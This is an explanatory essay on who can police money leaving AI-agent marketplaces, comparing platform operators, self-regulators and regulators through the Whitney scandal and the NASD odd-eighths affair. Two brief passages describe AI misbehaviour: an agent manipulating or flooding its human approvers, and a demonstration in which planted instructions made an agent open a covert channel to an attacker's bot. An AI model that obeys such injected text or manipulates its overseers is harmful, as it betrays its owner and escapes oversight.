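# Private platform operators versus public regulators as enforcers of an economic perimeter

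## What is an economic perimeter, and who can enforce one?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying or negotiating, on behalf of a person or firm. Agents have begun to trade with one another as well as with people. In early 2026, several websites appeared where agents take paid work. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025, since updated) lists ClawGig and Dotblack, which advertised gigs and registered agents, and ClawTasks, Clawlancer and WORQ, which emphasised bounties, escrow or subcontracting between agents. These sites resemble freelance sites for people, with listings, bids, public profiles and ratings, but they are more fragile.

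An economic perimeter is a line around markets like these that money or financial risk may cross only under set conditions. The company that runs a market could enforce it through its terms of service, a public authority could enforce it as in finance, or a private body could enforce it under a public authority's supervision.

### The sandbox economy

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly at Google DeepMind. In the paper, a "sandbox economy" is a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents transact with one another. Its permeability is the extent to which events in it can affect the human economy, and vice versa.

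Sandbox economies vary in origin and permeability. People may build one intentionally, or one may emerge spontaneously as they adopt agents, and it can be anywhere from sealed to fully open. A laboratory market for safe experiments would be intentional and sealed. Early proposals for AI sandboxes have mostly been intentional and permeable. A spontaneous economy might still end up partly closed, for instance if people and agents find it awkward to pay each other. A spontaneous and fully permeable one is hardly a sandbox, since its agents simply take part in the existing economy. Tomašev and colleagues expect roughly this outcome unless people change course.

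The case for insulation rests largely on speed. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading helped wipe roughly $1 trillion off US share values for a short time. If agents set off a similar crash in a permeable sandbox, the losses could spread to firms and households that had never dealt with an agent.

Sealing the sandbox completely would prevent that, but would also make the sandbox useless. Agents work for people and firms who pay for computing in ordinary money and want results they can use, so credits that can never leave the market are worth nothing to them. In a second paper, *Distributional AGI Safety*, several of the same researchers call this difficulty "the leakage problem" (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). They point out that an agent market gets its value from affecting the real world, but every channel through which it does so is also a possible route for harm. They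 worry mainly about dangerous AI capabilities getting out, but the same reasoning applies to money. They propose a sandbox whose channels are all defined, monitored and gated, with people approving financial transactions before they take effect outside. They concede that a capable system might manipulate those people or send them more requests than they could check.

A special currency for agents is one possible gate. Agents would trade in credits at high speed, and the credits could be converted to or from ordinary money only at an exchange. An owner might buy credits to secure a computing budget, or convert them back into a budget for acting in the outside world. Tomašev and colleagues accept that such exchanges may be necessary, but want rules, and perhaps human oversight, to stop them from undoing the insulation.

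Their most important claim for enforcement is that no single actor controls permeability. They treat it as a collective property that results from human choices, but changing it means solving a collective action problem, because each party does better by leaving the effort to others. An operator can close the exits of its own market, but this achieves little if its credits also work in a second market that pays out in dollars. Owners who dislike the closure can also take their agents elsewhere.

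Permeability also depends on how much of the whole economy runs through the sandbox. If most of a country's wholesale purchasing went through agent markets, a breakdown there would hurt ordinary firms even if nobody had converted a credit into dollars. This claim is based on reasoning rather than measurement. It seems hard to dispute for linked markets, but it is weaker for an isolated market whose operator issues the only currency and controls every exit.

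### The regulatory perimeter

Finance already has a related boundary called the regulatory perimeter, the legal line around activities that need a financial licence and come under public supervision. In the United Kingdom, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) licenses most of these activities, and HM Treasury (2025) describes the perimeter as defining which financial services require the FCA's authorisation. Its legal force comes from a provision of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, *The general prohibition*, under which nobody may carry on a regulated activity in the UK unless authorised or exempt.

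Suppose a shopkeeper takes in £500 from each of forty neighbours. Under the FCA's *PERG 2.7 Activities*, a chapter of its guidance manual, this counts as deposit-taking inside the perimeter if the shopkeeper lends the money to others or uses it to finance a material part of the shop's business, but not if the cash sits in a safe.

The perimeter also depends on a business test, which the FCA's *PERG 2 Authorisation and regulated activities* explains. A person who takes deposits only on particular occasions, and does not offer to do so day to day, stays outside the perimeter. Anyone who carries on a regulated activity without authorisation risks up to two years in prison and an unlimited fine, though it is a defence to have taken all reasonable precautions. The courts may also refuse to enforce the resulting contracts.

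An operator that holds customers' dollars while their agents trade would have to ask the same question as the shopkeeper. Paying for its servers out of those balances could bring it inside the perimeter. It would also have to check whether any exclusions apply and whether its credits count as electronic money, since issuing electronic money is a separate regulated activity.

Whether an AI system falls inside the perimeter depends more on the activity than on the technology. In its perimeter report of March 2026, the FCA places general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude outside the perimeter when people ask them about money, while a language model that a firm deploys specifically to give financial advice probably falls inside. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which joins the FCA to the UK's competition, data protection and communications regulators, treats trading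 agents similarly. According to its discussion paper *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), which has no policy force, all four regulators agree that existing law applies to agents. The paper adds that a retailer whose shopping assistant gave regulated advice or arranged financial deals could need FCA authorisation.

Government and Parliament set the FCA's perimeter, and they can take years to change it. The FCA first publicly raised the position of cryptoassets in June 2019, and the legal instrument that created seven regulated cryptoasset activities dates from February 2026. The FCA and the Treasury are now considering payments made by agents, among other developments, as they rework the rules on payments.

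An economic perimeter can therefore differ from the regulatory perimeter. Money may leave a sandbox economy in breach of the economy's rules without anyone doing anything that needs a licence.

### Three kinds of enforcer

The platform operator is the company that runs the market, writes its terms of service and usually earns from its activity. It enforces the perimeter by contract and by code. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, sorts deployments of agents by how much governance the agents share. They range from those where a single organisation governs every agent to those where agents deal with unknown parties on the open internet and there is "no perimeter to contain failures within". Marketplaces fall in between, with many organisations taking part and a mediating platform setting the terms.

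Such a platform can tie each agent to a verifiable owner, hold transactions for a cooling-off period, watch for patterns across all participants and suspend agents automatically. Reid and colleagues list these as possible controls but do not measure how well each would work.

Operators also have mixed reasons for their rules. *Delegation Rights* (2026) grants that a platform may restrict automated agents to prevent fraud, protect privacy or manage the load on its systems. A blanket ban on agents that users have authorised may also protect the platform from new intermediaries working for its customers. It is hard to tell from the ban alone which reason is behind it.

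A public supervisor, such as the FCA, is a state body with legal power to license, inspect and sanction firms. For agent markets, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that regulators should be able to revoke the digital credentials an agent uses to prove its standing. They add that the law might even ban transactions with unregistered agents.

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) falls between platform operators and public regulators. It is a private body, such as a stock exchange or a brokers' association, with a legal duty to police its members under a public supervisor. A voluntary industry club has no such duty. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares ways of governing AI models in use, finds that voluntary self-regulation binds members but not companies that stay out or people who run openly available models on their own machines. Voluntary bodies do have an advantage where companies' systems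 differ too much for one statute to fit, because members can agree on a common practice. But voluntary bodies can also close, as the Lending Standards Board, a British self-regulatory body, did. While shutting down, it warned that nobody would then oversee unregulated lending to small businesses. A statute can strengthen an SRO by making membership a condition of doing business.

Some designers would rather rely on software. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes rules written as blockchain code, though human owners still answer for their agents.

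The table compares typical cases, and individual bodies vary.

| | Platform operator | Self-regulatory organization | Public supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Contract: users accept its terms of service | Statute and membership rules, under a public supervisor | Statute |
| What it can see | Every trade on its own systems, as it happens; little beyond them | Members' records, across many firms | Reports that firms must file and whatever inspections turn up; little about firms outside the regulatory perimeter |
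| Whom it can reach | Account holders | Members and their staff | Licensed firms, and unlicensed ones that carry on a regulated activity in its territory |
| Sanctions | Blocked trades, frozen credits, suspension, removal | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Fines, loss of licence, court orders, prosecution |
| Duties to outsiders | Few beyond general law, such as consumer and competition law | A legal duty to police members | Statutory aims, such as protecting consumers and market integrity |
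| Rights of appeal | Whatever the contract offers, then arbitration or a court | An internal panel, then usually the public supervisor and the courts | A tribunal or court |
| Who pays for it | The operator, out of its revenue | Members, through fees | Licensed firms through fees, or taxpayers |

### One leak, step by step

A leak is money or financial risk that crosses the perimeter against its rules. For example, agents in a market might pay one another in credits. Owners may buy credits from the operator at ten cents each and spend them on work or computing time, but the terms of service forbid them to sell credits for dollars.

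1. A design firm's agent earns 100,000 credits, more than the firm can use.
2. The firm offers them on an outside message board for $8,000, which is $2,000 below the operator's price. A buyer pays by bank transfer.
3. To hand over the credits, the firm's agent "buys" a worthless one-page report from the buyer's agent for 100,000 credits.
4. Other owners copy the trick. A dealer begins to quote daily prices for credits and to lend dollars to companies that pledge credits as security. From then on, a collapse inside the market costs people dollars outside it.

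The operator can see all of the third step but none of the second. A payment of a hundred thousand credits for one page looks odd, and software can search the ledger for similar payments. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev and colleagues, suggests looking for circular transactions and similar anomalies. A single odd purchase might still be an agent's honest mistake. The operator can hold or reverse the credit transfer, or suspend both accounts, but it cannot trace the bank transfer or act against a dealer who never opened an account.

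Suspension may not last either. Reid and colleagues note that an agent's record deters misconduct only if its identity persists, since otherwise it can return under a new one. Agents can also make the deal out of sight. In a demonstration that Reid and colleagues cite, the security firm Zenity Labs used planted instructions to make an agent open a new chat connection, through which it took messages from an attacker's Telegram bot.

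An SRO for agent markets could do more than the operator if the design firm and the dealer were both members. It could demand their bank records, match the $8,000 to the 100,000 credits, and fine or expel them. If neither were a member, it could do little more than the operator, unless the law required dealers in credits to join.

The public supervisor must first ask whether the law covers the activity, and under the UK rules the answer differs from step to step. The design firm's one-off sale is unlikely to count as a financial business, because the FCA looks at continuity, scale and commercial purpose. The dealer who quotes prices every day is much more likely to count, but the activity must also be one that the law lists. Treating the credits as electronic money would not cover the dealer, because the regulated activity is issuing the money, and the operator issues the credits. The new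 cryptoasset rules might cover the dealer, but most cryptoasset activities were still outside the perimeter when the FCA reported in March 2026. Once the new rules apply, a dealer without authorisation would commit a crime if the credits count as cryptoassets and the dealing is one of the seven listed activities, even if the dealer never accepted the operator's terms.

The lending is harder to regulate. The FCA regulates business loans only below £25,000, and only to sole traders, small partnerships and similar unincorporated borrowers. A loan to a limited company against credits would generally fall outside its remit, even though such loans are how trouble in the sandbox causes losses elsewhere. A dealer who worked entirely from abroad might also be out of reach, since the general prohibition covers only activities carried on in the UK. Even with a strong case, the supervisor would need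 the ledger, which the operator keeps, to prove where the credits went.

The operator therefore sees the leak first and most clearly, and it can stop the transfer without waiting for a court. It also wrote the rule that the design firm broke, so it could choose not to enforce that rule, or change it to let owners sell credits freely. If it changed the rule, the sales would no longer count as a leak under the market's own rules, but the dealer's loans would be just as risky. The operator may have little reason to stop owners from cashing out if some of them join the market because they know they can.

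## Why did governments let stock exchanges police themselves?

For more than a century the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), much like a platform operator, wrote rules for its members and was free to decide whether to enforce them. In 1934 the US Congress made enforcement a legal duty but left the exchange to carry it out, largely because a federal agency big enough to police every broker looked too expensive and clumsy.

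### From private club to public duty

New York cracked down on open-air auctions of securities after Wall Street's first major crash, in 1792. That May, twenty-four brokers agreed to deal mainly with one another and to charge at least a minimum commission, as Irwin, Lane and colleagues (2012) recount in *Self-Regulation of the American Retail Securities Markets*. In 1817 members of the group founded the New York exchange, with seventeen rules on trading, admission and discipline. New York's highest court later called the exchange a "business club", which left it free to discipline members as it saw fit.

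An exchange's main sanction was expulsion, which members feared because membership was lucrative. Karmel (2007) argues in *Is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority a Government Agency?* that fixed commissions gave brokers a reason to remain members and follow the exchange's standards. By the same logic, suspension from an agent market does little to deter an agent that can earn as much elsewhere.

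The governors could suspend or expel a member for "conduct or proceeding inconsistent with just and equitable principles of trade". Shortly before the 1934 law, Time reported that nobody could appeal their decisions. Platforms often reserve a similarly open-ended right to remove accounts.

The crash of 1929 turned the public against this arrangement. A Senate inquiry heard about "pools", in which traders bought a share together to push up its price and then sold it to latecomers. The exchange's president, Richard Whitney, told the inquiry's staff that the exchange was "a perfect institution". Traflet's *Lessons in Crisis Mismanagement from the 1929 Crash* describes how Whitney's faction resisted outside supervision while a minority of members, mostly brokers who served the public, worked with the reformers.

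The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and required exchanges to register with it and regulate their members. The SEC could change an exchange's rules, but it meant to do so only when the exchange would not change them itself. William O. Douglas, who became SEC chairman in 1937, compared this power to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door.

### The Whitney scandal

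On March 8, 1938, the exchange announced that it had suspended Whitney's firm for insolvency. Nine days later it expelled Whitney, who pleaded guilty to grand larceny and went to Sing Sing prison. According to the SEC's *Report on Investigation* (1938), the firm had been insolvent for at least three and a half years. Whitney had first taken a customer's securities in 1926 and had done so regularly since 1930.

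Whitney also stole from the exchange's Gratuity Fund, on which members' widows and children depended. Beschloss notes in *Why few people know who Richard Whitney was or what his crime was* that Whitney was a trustee of the fund. During the same years, he was the exchange's president and sat on its governing board. Traflet adds that he also sat on the Business Conduct Committee, which investigated members, and thinks these positions helped him escape detection.

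The exchange eventually caught Whitney through a routine form. It had long required financial statements from firms that dealt with the public, but Whitney's firm was exempt because it dealt with brokers and banks. Late in 1937 the exchange extended the requirement to such firms. Whitney asked for more time, which made the exchange curious, and it sent an accountant to check the figures, according to Time's *Ex-Knight*. Whitney then offered to sell his membership if the exchange dropped the charges, pleading, "I mean the Stock Exchange to millions of people." Charles Gay, who had succeeded Whitney as president in 1935, announced the suspension instead.

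The scandal broke a deadlock over who should run the exchange. Specialists and floor traders, who were content to trade with each other, owned half the seats but held two-thirds of the places on the board, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*. Douglas had been pressing for change since the autumn of 1937. Within hours of Whitney's expulsion, the exchange adopted a new constitution with a professional staff and a full-time paid president. The reformed board included three representatives of the public. Later that year the exchange announced plans to conduct surprise audits and cap each broker's debts at fifteen times working capital.

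### Extending the duty to dealers

Many securities traded outside any exchange, between dealers who belonged to no organisation that could expel them. In 1933 these dealers set up a committee to publish good practices, and in 1936 a voluntary national organisation replaced it. The SEC's 2004 *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation* says that this experience persuaded the SEC and industry leaders that an association needed official legal status to police its market.

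The Maloney Act of 1938 let associations of securities dealers register with the SEC as self-regulators, and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) did so the next year. Membership was legally voluntary until 1983, when Congress made it compulsory for almost every broker and dealer registered with the SEC.

For decades the SEC mostly let self-regulatory bodies lead. A large SEC study from 1961 to 1963 found that these bodies naturally tended to protect member firms, and that their enforcement faltered without vigilant SEC oversight. In 1975 Congress responded to this and later troubles by letting the SEC initiate rule changes as well as approve them, and by giving it a larger role in discipline. The amendments also required each body to have at least one director who represented companies and investors and had no tie to a broker or dealer.

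### What a self-regulatory organization owes

The U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* sets out the resulting bargain. A self-regulatory organization may write rules and punish members, but it takes on duties that an ordinary platform's contract typically does not impose on the operator. Consumer, competition or other general law may add duties for the operator.

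| | SRO under US securities law | Ordinary terms of service |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing the rules | It must obey the law and its own rules and, unless it has a reasonable excuse, make members obey its rules; exchanges and dealers' associations must also make members obey securities law | The operator reserves a right to enforce but rarely promises to use it |
| Changing the rules | It must file each change with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and usually has to approve it | The operator posts new terms, and users accept them or leave |
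| Outside amendment | The SEC may add, delete or rewrite rules | Nobody outside can rewrite the terms, though a court may refuse to enforce one |
| Appeals | It must report final penalties and refusals of access, and the SEC can overturn them | The operator may offer an internal appeal; after that comes arbitration or a court |
| Penalties for the enforcer | The SEC may censure it, limit its activities, suspend or revoke its registration, and remove its officers | The contract provides none, although users may leave or sue |

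If the operator of the credit market described earlier wanted to let owners sell credits for dollars, it could post the new rule tonight under its terms of service. An SRO would have to file the change with the SEC and explain its purpose. The SEC would normally have 45 days after publication, or 90 with an extension, to approve the change, reject it or open proceedings. A contested change could take 240 days. If the SEC missed its deadlines, the rule would count as approved.

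The operator might prefer to leave the ban in place and quietly stop enforcing it. An SRO that did this would commit a violation unless it had a reasonable excuse. The SEC could suspend its registration for up to a year or revoke it, and could remove a director who had failed to enforce the rules. This is the largest difference between the two systems, because terms of service bind users far more than they bind the company that wrote them.

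A member suspended by a self-regulatory organization (SRO) has thirty days to ask the SEC for a review, although the suspension normally stays in force meanwhile. The SEC can reduce a penalty that it finds excessive or oppressive, or that burdens competition without good reason. If an SRO shuts out a firm on grounds that turn out to be false, the SEC must order it to let the firm in.

The statute does let SROs make some changes without the SEC's prior approval. Fee changes and new interpretations of existing rules take effect as soon as the SRO files them, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them. An SRO that wanted to loosen a boundary could therefore try calling the change an interpretation, and the SEC would have to notice in time to suspend it.

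### The case for delegation

Cost was a major consideration for Congress. In 1938 it warned that direct regulation would mean "a pronounced expansion" of the SEC, with more branch offices and much more public spending. Delegation shifted much of the expense to the industry, which paid through fees. John Dickinson, an assistant secretary of commerce, conceded that exchanges might be less diligent than the government wished, but he thought the ineffectiveness of direct government regulation beyond a certain point would outweigh this drawback.

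Governments also let exchanges police themselves because trading practices were complicated, and people who worked close to the market could write better rules and recognise a suspicious trade sooner.

Private bodies could also punish conduct that was unethical but legal. A government usually needs a fairly precise law to penalise someone, and it must follow formal procedure. In the SEC's *Memorandum of Conference* (1938), Douglas doubted that the SEC could constitutionally adopt a standard as vague as "just and equitable principles of trade". A private association could apply such a standard to its own members.

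An operator of an agent market could make all of these arguments for itself. It holds the ledger, pays for its own monitoring, and can suspend an agent for a trick no statute covers.

The legal scholar Paul Mahoney goes further in *The Exchange as Regulator* (1997), arguing that exchanges were probably better regulators than government agencies and would be again. His argument in *Public and Private Rule Making in Securities Markets* (2003), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, is based on incentives rather than expertise, since any regulator can hire experts. Exchanges and their members earn more when investors trade more, and investors trade less in a market they think is crooked. An exchange should therefore adopt any protection that investors value at more than it costs, and Mahoney expects exchanges owned by shareholders to have an even stronger reason to do so.

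Adam Pritchard, another legal scholar, explains in the Cato magazine *Regulation* (2003) why an exchange gains from catching insiders. Market makers cannot tell which customers have inside information, and they lose money to those who do. To cover these losses, they widen the gap between their buying and selling prices, which makes trading more expensive for everyone and drives some people away. An exchange that catches insiders can win this business back. Oesterle, a third Cato author, concludes in *Securities Markets Regulation* that exchanges would compete to be honest even if the law did not make them self-regulatory organizations (SROs).

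Mahoney also offers historical evidence. By the late 1920s the NYSE required newly listed companies to provide audited annual accounts, and the economist George Benston found that listed companies largely complied with the exchange's requirements. The SEC based its first disclosure forms on those requirements. Mahoney's research found little support for the belief that poor disclosure had let large traders manipulate prices, which weakens one of the main charges from the Senate inquiry.

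Mahoney argues that governments have bad incentives too. Politicians take an interest in securities markets mainly after a crash, when voters want someone to blame and established firms can ask for rules that hold back their rivals. The Maloney Act, for example, allowed the NASD to ban volume discounts, as the investment banks had wanted.

Pritchard accepts that the incentive has gaps. A trader who corners a market, by buying so much of something that others must pay the trader's price, may increase trading volume, so the exchange has less reason to intervene. Executives who loot their own companies may barely affect volume. Mahoney also grants that an exchange will do too little to protect people who are not its customers, but considers this effect small for company disclosure. The effect would probably be large for an economic perimeter, which exists mainly to protect people outside the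 market.

### Testing the claim against Whitney

Whitney's case ought to favour the private enforcers, because an exchange can punish a member with anything from a small fine to expulsion, and it had a strong reason to stop a broker from stealing from customers. Mahoney's evidence is mostly about listed companies, which are harder for an exchange to punish well because delisting a company also hurts its investors.

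Yet Whitney stole for eight years before the SEC existed and for almost four years afterwards. Investors have no reason to leave a dishonest broker if they believe he is honest. Mahoney answers that a few well-informed investors can discover the truth and trade on it, so that everyone else can learn of it from prices. But Whitney's firm was a partnership with no shares to sell, and some of the best-informed people on Wall Street kept quiet.

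In November 1937 Thomas Lamont, a partner at J. P. Morgan & Co., lent $1,082,000 to his fellow partner George Whitney, Richard Whitney's brother, to replace what was missing from the Gratuity Fund. The SEC concluded that Lamont and George Whitney had known of the misconduct and had not reported it to the exchange's authorities, which let Richard stay in business for months. It blamed an "unwritten code of silence". According to Time's *Code of Silence*, J. P. Morgan & Co. replied that there had been no concealment, because the fund's chairman, an officer of the exchange, had personally demanded the securities back. If so, the exchange had reason to be suspicious roughly four months before it acted.

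The SEC referred the testimony to the exchange, giving its new management a chance to punish conduct that was arguably unethical but perhaps not illegal. On December 14, 1938, with 29 governors present, the board voted to do nothing. The only dissenter was Robert Hutchins, president of the University of Chicago and one of the governors who represented the public. According to the SEC memorandum, about ten governors saw no guilt and wished the attempts at secrecy had succeeded. Most of the others thought there probably was guilt but that bad publicity had been punishment enough.

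This is a serious problem for the incentive argument. A market that depends on its reputation gains from preventing fraud, but once a fraud has happened, the market may gain more from hiding it. The governors believed that a formal censure would discredit the exchange more than inaction would.

Exchanges also applied the rules unequally. Douglas guessed that the board would have acted vigorously against someone less powerful than a Morgan partner. William McChesney Martin, the exchange's reforming president, and Paul Shields, a governor, agreed, and accepted that the exchange needed to be able "to pass the buck" to the SEC in such cases. Martin (1939) later disputed the motives Douglas ascribed to the board but agreed that the division of disciplinary power needed to be reviewed.

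In the exchange's favor, it found the insolvency before the SEC did, although the SEC had been responsible for supervising exchanges during most of the time the firm was insolvent. An SEC (1938) draft report described the record of exchange firms on financial failures as "exceptionally good", so Whitney may have been a rare case. However, market incentives alone did not produce the form that exposed Whitney. In Time's view, the exchange had extended its reporting rule to get ahead of the SEC.

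Mahoney proposes that exchanges write most of the rules and the SEC enforce them. He concedes that government is better at investigating and punishing, since it can compel testimony and search premises. In 1938 this arrangement would have taken the decision about the Morgan partners away from their colleagues, but it might not have changed the result. The governors read "just and equitable principles of trade" as covering only business dealings, so a member who kept quiet about another member's insolvency had not broken that rule.

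## What did the brokers' regulator do when enforcement would cost its members money?

Few other members of the exchange gained from Richard Whitney's thefts. In the 1990s the NASD, the dealers' association that had become a self-regulator in 1939, faced a harder test, because many of its members profited daily from a practice it should have investigated. The SEC concluded in an August 1996 report that the NASD had known of evidence of the practice by 1990 and had not looked into it.

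The NASD also owned Nasdaq, the electronic stock market where this happened. Nasdaq opened in 1971 and by 1996 was the second-largest stock market in the United States, with nearly 6,000 securities. Like a platform operator, the NASD both ran a market and policed it, but as a self-regulatory organization it had a legal duty to enforce the rules.

### The even-eighths convention

Trading on Nasdaq went through market makers, dealers who stand ready to buy and sell a security. A dealer's bid is the price at which it will buy, its ask is the price at which it will sell, and the spread is the gap between the two. Several dealers usually quoted the same stock, and Nasdaq's screens displayed the highest bid and the lowest ask among them. The SEC illustrated this with three dealers:

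| | Bid | Ask | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer A | $20.00 | $20.75 | $0.75 |
| Dealer B | $20.25 | $21.00 | $0.75 |
| Dealer C | $20.50 | $21.25 | $0.75 |
| Best prices on the screen | $20.50 (C) | $20.75 (A) | $0.25 |

Small customers normally traded at the best prices, so they paid the gap in the bottom row. Someone who bought 1,000 shares at $20.75 and immediately sold them at $20.50 would lose $250. If the best prices were an eighth of a dollar apart, the loss would be $125.

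Nasdaq allowed quotes in eighths of a dollar for stocks at $10 or more. By convention, though, dealers used only even eighths ($20, $20.25, $20.50) in any stock where their own spreads were three-quarters of a dollar or wider, and every eighth in stocks where their spreads were narrower. Different even-eighth prices are at least a quarter of a dollar apart, so the $125 round trip could not happen at the displayed prices. Before May 1994, about 78% of the more than 1,900 US stocks priced above $10 in Nasdaq's top tier were even-eighth stocks.

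Competition did not quickly end this, because offering a better price won a Nasdaq dealer little business. A dealer who received a customer's order usually filled it in-house at the best price on the screen, even if a rival had posted that price. Many dealers also paid brokers to send them orders. A dealer who raised the best bid by an eighth of a dollar therefore gained few orders, while forcing all its rivals to pay their own customers an eighth more.

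Rivals also punished traders who broke the convention, phoning to tell them they were unprofessional or were ruining the market. One firm that narrowed spreads received anonymous calls from people who put on an accent and ordered Chinese food, a play on the traders' derogatory name for such quotes. Some dealers refused to trade with offenders. One trader said he had given in to the calls because "as a junior trader, I wanted to be accepted".

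The pattern in the dealers' public quotes does not seem to come from an innocent preference for round numbers, though prices in many markets do cluster on them. The SEC could test this because the same dealers also used Instinet, a private trading system closed to ordinary investors, where such a preference should also have shown up. On Instinet, they used odd and even eighths almost equally, for the same stocks and in trades of similar size. Their quotes there were anonymous and did not affect the prices they had to give the public, and about 85% were better than the best public price.

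### How outsiders found it

Two finance professors noticed the pattern before any regulator acted on it. William Christie, then a junior faculty member at Vanderbilt's Owen School, and Paul Schultz of Ohio State University stumbled across it in trading data, according to the school's *Even Eighths Seemed Odd*.

Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, compared 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks with 100 stocks of similar price and market value on the New York and American exchanges (charts reproduced in Eisenbeiss, 2002). Odd-eighth quotes were almost absent in 70 of the Nasdaq stocks, including Apple and Lotus. Neither differences in trading activity nor other factors that usually affect spreads explained this. Christie and Schultz also rejected a theory that traders settle on coarse price steps to make bargaining quicker. They suspected that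 dealers were colluding without an explicit agreement.

The Financial Economists Roundtable, a group of senior finance scholars, was sceptical that Nasdaq dealers could sustain effective collusion. More than 500 firms made markets on Nasdaq, and the average stock had eleven dealers, any of whom could undercut the rest. The Justice Department's antitrust investigators found no evidence of an express agreement among all the dealers, and the SEC's findings were consistent with that. But the phone calls partly resolve the doubt, because dealers could use them to punish undercutting without first negotiating a deal.

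The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported the study on May 26, and Nasdaq immediately condemned most of it. The next day, spreads in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft fell by nearly half, according to *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994). Apple's followed on the next trading day. In Apple and Microsoft, virtually all dealers switched to odd eighths together.

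The newspapers may not have been the only reason spreads narrowed. On May 24, about a hundred traders had met at the offices of the investment bank Bear Stearns, where NASD officers showed slides of these stocks' spreads and urged dealers to narrow them. On calls that the SEC later obtained, traders credited both the meeting and the study. The first firm to narrow Microsoft's spread cited a recent stock split, but this would not explain the change in the other stocks. Cisco's spread narrowed partly because a trader angry about Microsoft wanted to punish the firm responsible, which traded a lot of Cisco. The trader, who told a colleague "It's the end of your profits," cut Cisco's spread, and three other dealers followed within three minutes.

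Dealers could quote these stocks in odd eighths as soon as they wanted to, which suggests that their costs had not required a quarter-dollar spread.

### What the NASD knew

In August 1989 the New York Stock Exchange wrote to a company listed on Nasdaq, arguing that Nasdaq's spreads were wider than its own and urging the company to move. The NASD's Trading Committee discussed the letter on June 27, 1990. Seven of the nine members present worked for market makers. One described an "ethic" against narrowing spreads, and two others said that a dealer who tried it would get phone calls. The NASD's legal and market surveillance staff attended. The committee decided that the ethic was an "internal" matter for a traders' association, and the NASD opened no investigation.

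In 1992 a senior NASD executive looked into why spreads were widening. The average gap between the best buying and selling prices had grown from $0.226 in early 1989 to $0.369 in May 1992, a rise of 63%. In a memo of June 30, the executive listed several possible causes, including small-order trading and private systems such as Instinet. The executive also noted that Apple's quotes always moved in quarters while MCI's moved in eighths, and asked, "What's the difference?" The executive had heard from enough people to believe that dealers pressed one another to reverse any narrowing, but had no hard evidence, and recommended protecting dealers who competed on price.

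When senior managers discussed the memo in July, they asked for specific cases of intimidation, and the executive had none. NASD witnesses later gave this as their reason for not pursuing the matter. It is a poor excuse, because NASD had its own examiners and surveillance department, whose job was to find such cases.

The NASD wanted narrower spreads, mainly because it feared losing companies to New York. This partly tests Mahoney's argument that competition pushes a market to protect investors. Competition brought the problem to the committee's attention, but it led the NASD to plead with dealers and adjust its trading rules rather than investigate the dealers. Four years later, NASD officers were still showing traders charts of widening spreads.

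One of the rule changes, the "excess spread" rule, may have made things worse. It barred a dealer from quoting a spread wider than 125% of the average of the three narrowest in that stock. If a few dealers narrowed their spreads, the rest might have to follow, so dealers had another reason to stop anyone from narrowing theirs first. The NASD's own surveillance department warned in its 1993/1994 business plan that the new policy "may lead to collusion amongst firms to widen spreads".

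By late 1993 the NASD had a draft of the Christie and Schultz study. After the press reported on the study, the NASD's economists wrote a rebuttal, and the NASD hired outside economists, whom an internal memo called "our surrogates". In another project, on investors' trading costs, it had kept the right, for an extra $1,000, to stop a consultant from publishing the results. Between 1992 and 1994, annual marketing spending at the NASD and Nasdaq rose from about $24 million to $43 million, while the share of staff working in regulation fell from 37.7% to 35.7%.

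The NASD soon received the kind of specific case its managers had asked for. In June 1994 a small firm, Domestic Securities, narrowed the best spread in Intel from a quarter to an eighth, and a rival sent it the message "Pathetic" over Nasdaq's trading network. Domestic complained and attached a printout. The rival replied that it had sent the message only because Domestic had refused to trade. The NASD closed the case without checking its own records, which showed that Domestic had bought 1,000 shares of Intel from the rival. It reopened the case in the autumn, after the Los Angeles Times described how dealers had harassed Domestic, and gave one dealer a letter of warning, the lightest sanction available.

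### Strict with some members, lenient with others

The NASD could act vigorously when the complaints came from market makers. Many of their complaints concerned the Small Order Execution System (SOES), which filled small orders automatically at the best displayed prices. Many dealers had withdrawn from SOES during the crash of October 1987, leaving customers to try to reach them by phone, so the NASD made participation compulsory for market makers in 1988.

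A group of firms then built a business on the system. When news broke, they sent in customers' orders before slower dealers had updated their quotes, and closed the positions after prices had moved. Market makers called these firms "SOES bandits". The market makers' complaint had some merit, since the system was meant for ordinary small orders. They also said their losses forced them to quote wider spreads, but spreads did not narrow after the NASD halved the maximum order to 500 shares in January 1994.

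Market makers had an obligation of their own, the firm quote rule, which required them to trade at the prices they displayed. Traders called a breach "backing away". The NASD enforced the two sets of rules very differently:

| | Limits on SOES trading | Firm quote rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it mainly restrained | SOES firms and their customers | Market makers |
| How the NASD looked for breaches | A dedicated phone line, lists of SOES firms and four rounds of "sweep" examinations between 1991 and 1994 | It waited for complaints |
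| What a complaint could achieve | In one case, an examination the same day and cancelled trades | A process that could take months and never awarded the lost trade |
| Typical action | Disciplinary cases, and bans on using SOES for particular accounts | Letters of caution or small fines |

In January 1991 NASD examiners visited five SOES firms and found no breach of the SOES rules. They also found signs that market makers were backing away from their quotes, but the NASD did not follow up. Later that year it examined nine more SOES firms. It also brought an emergency proceeding against a SOES firm, one of only two such proceedings in its history, and a senior officer congratulated the staff on their service to "our market maker customers and the individual investor".

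From 1991 to 1994 the NASD brought only six formal backing-away actions against firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, a group that included the industry's larger firms. In 1995, after learning that the SEC was concerned, it brought thirteen.

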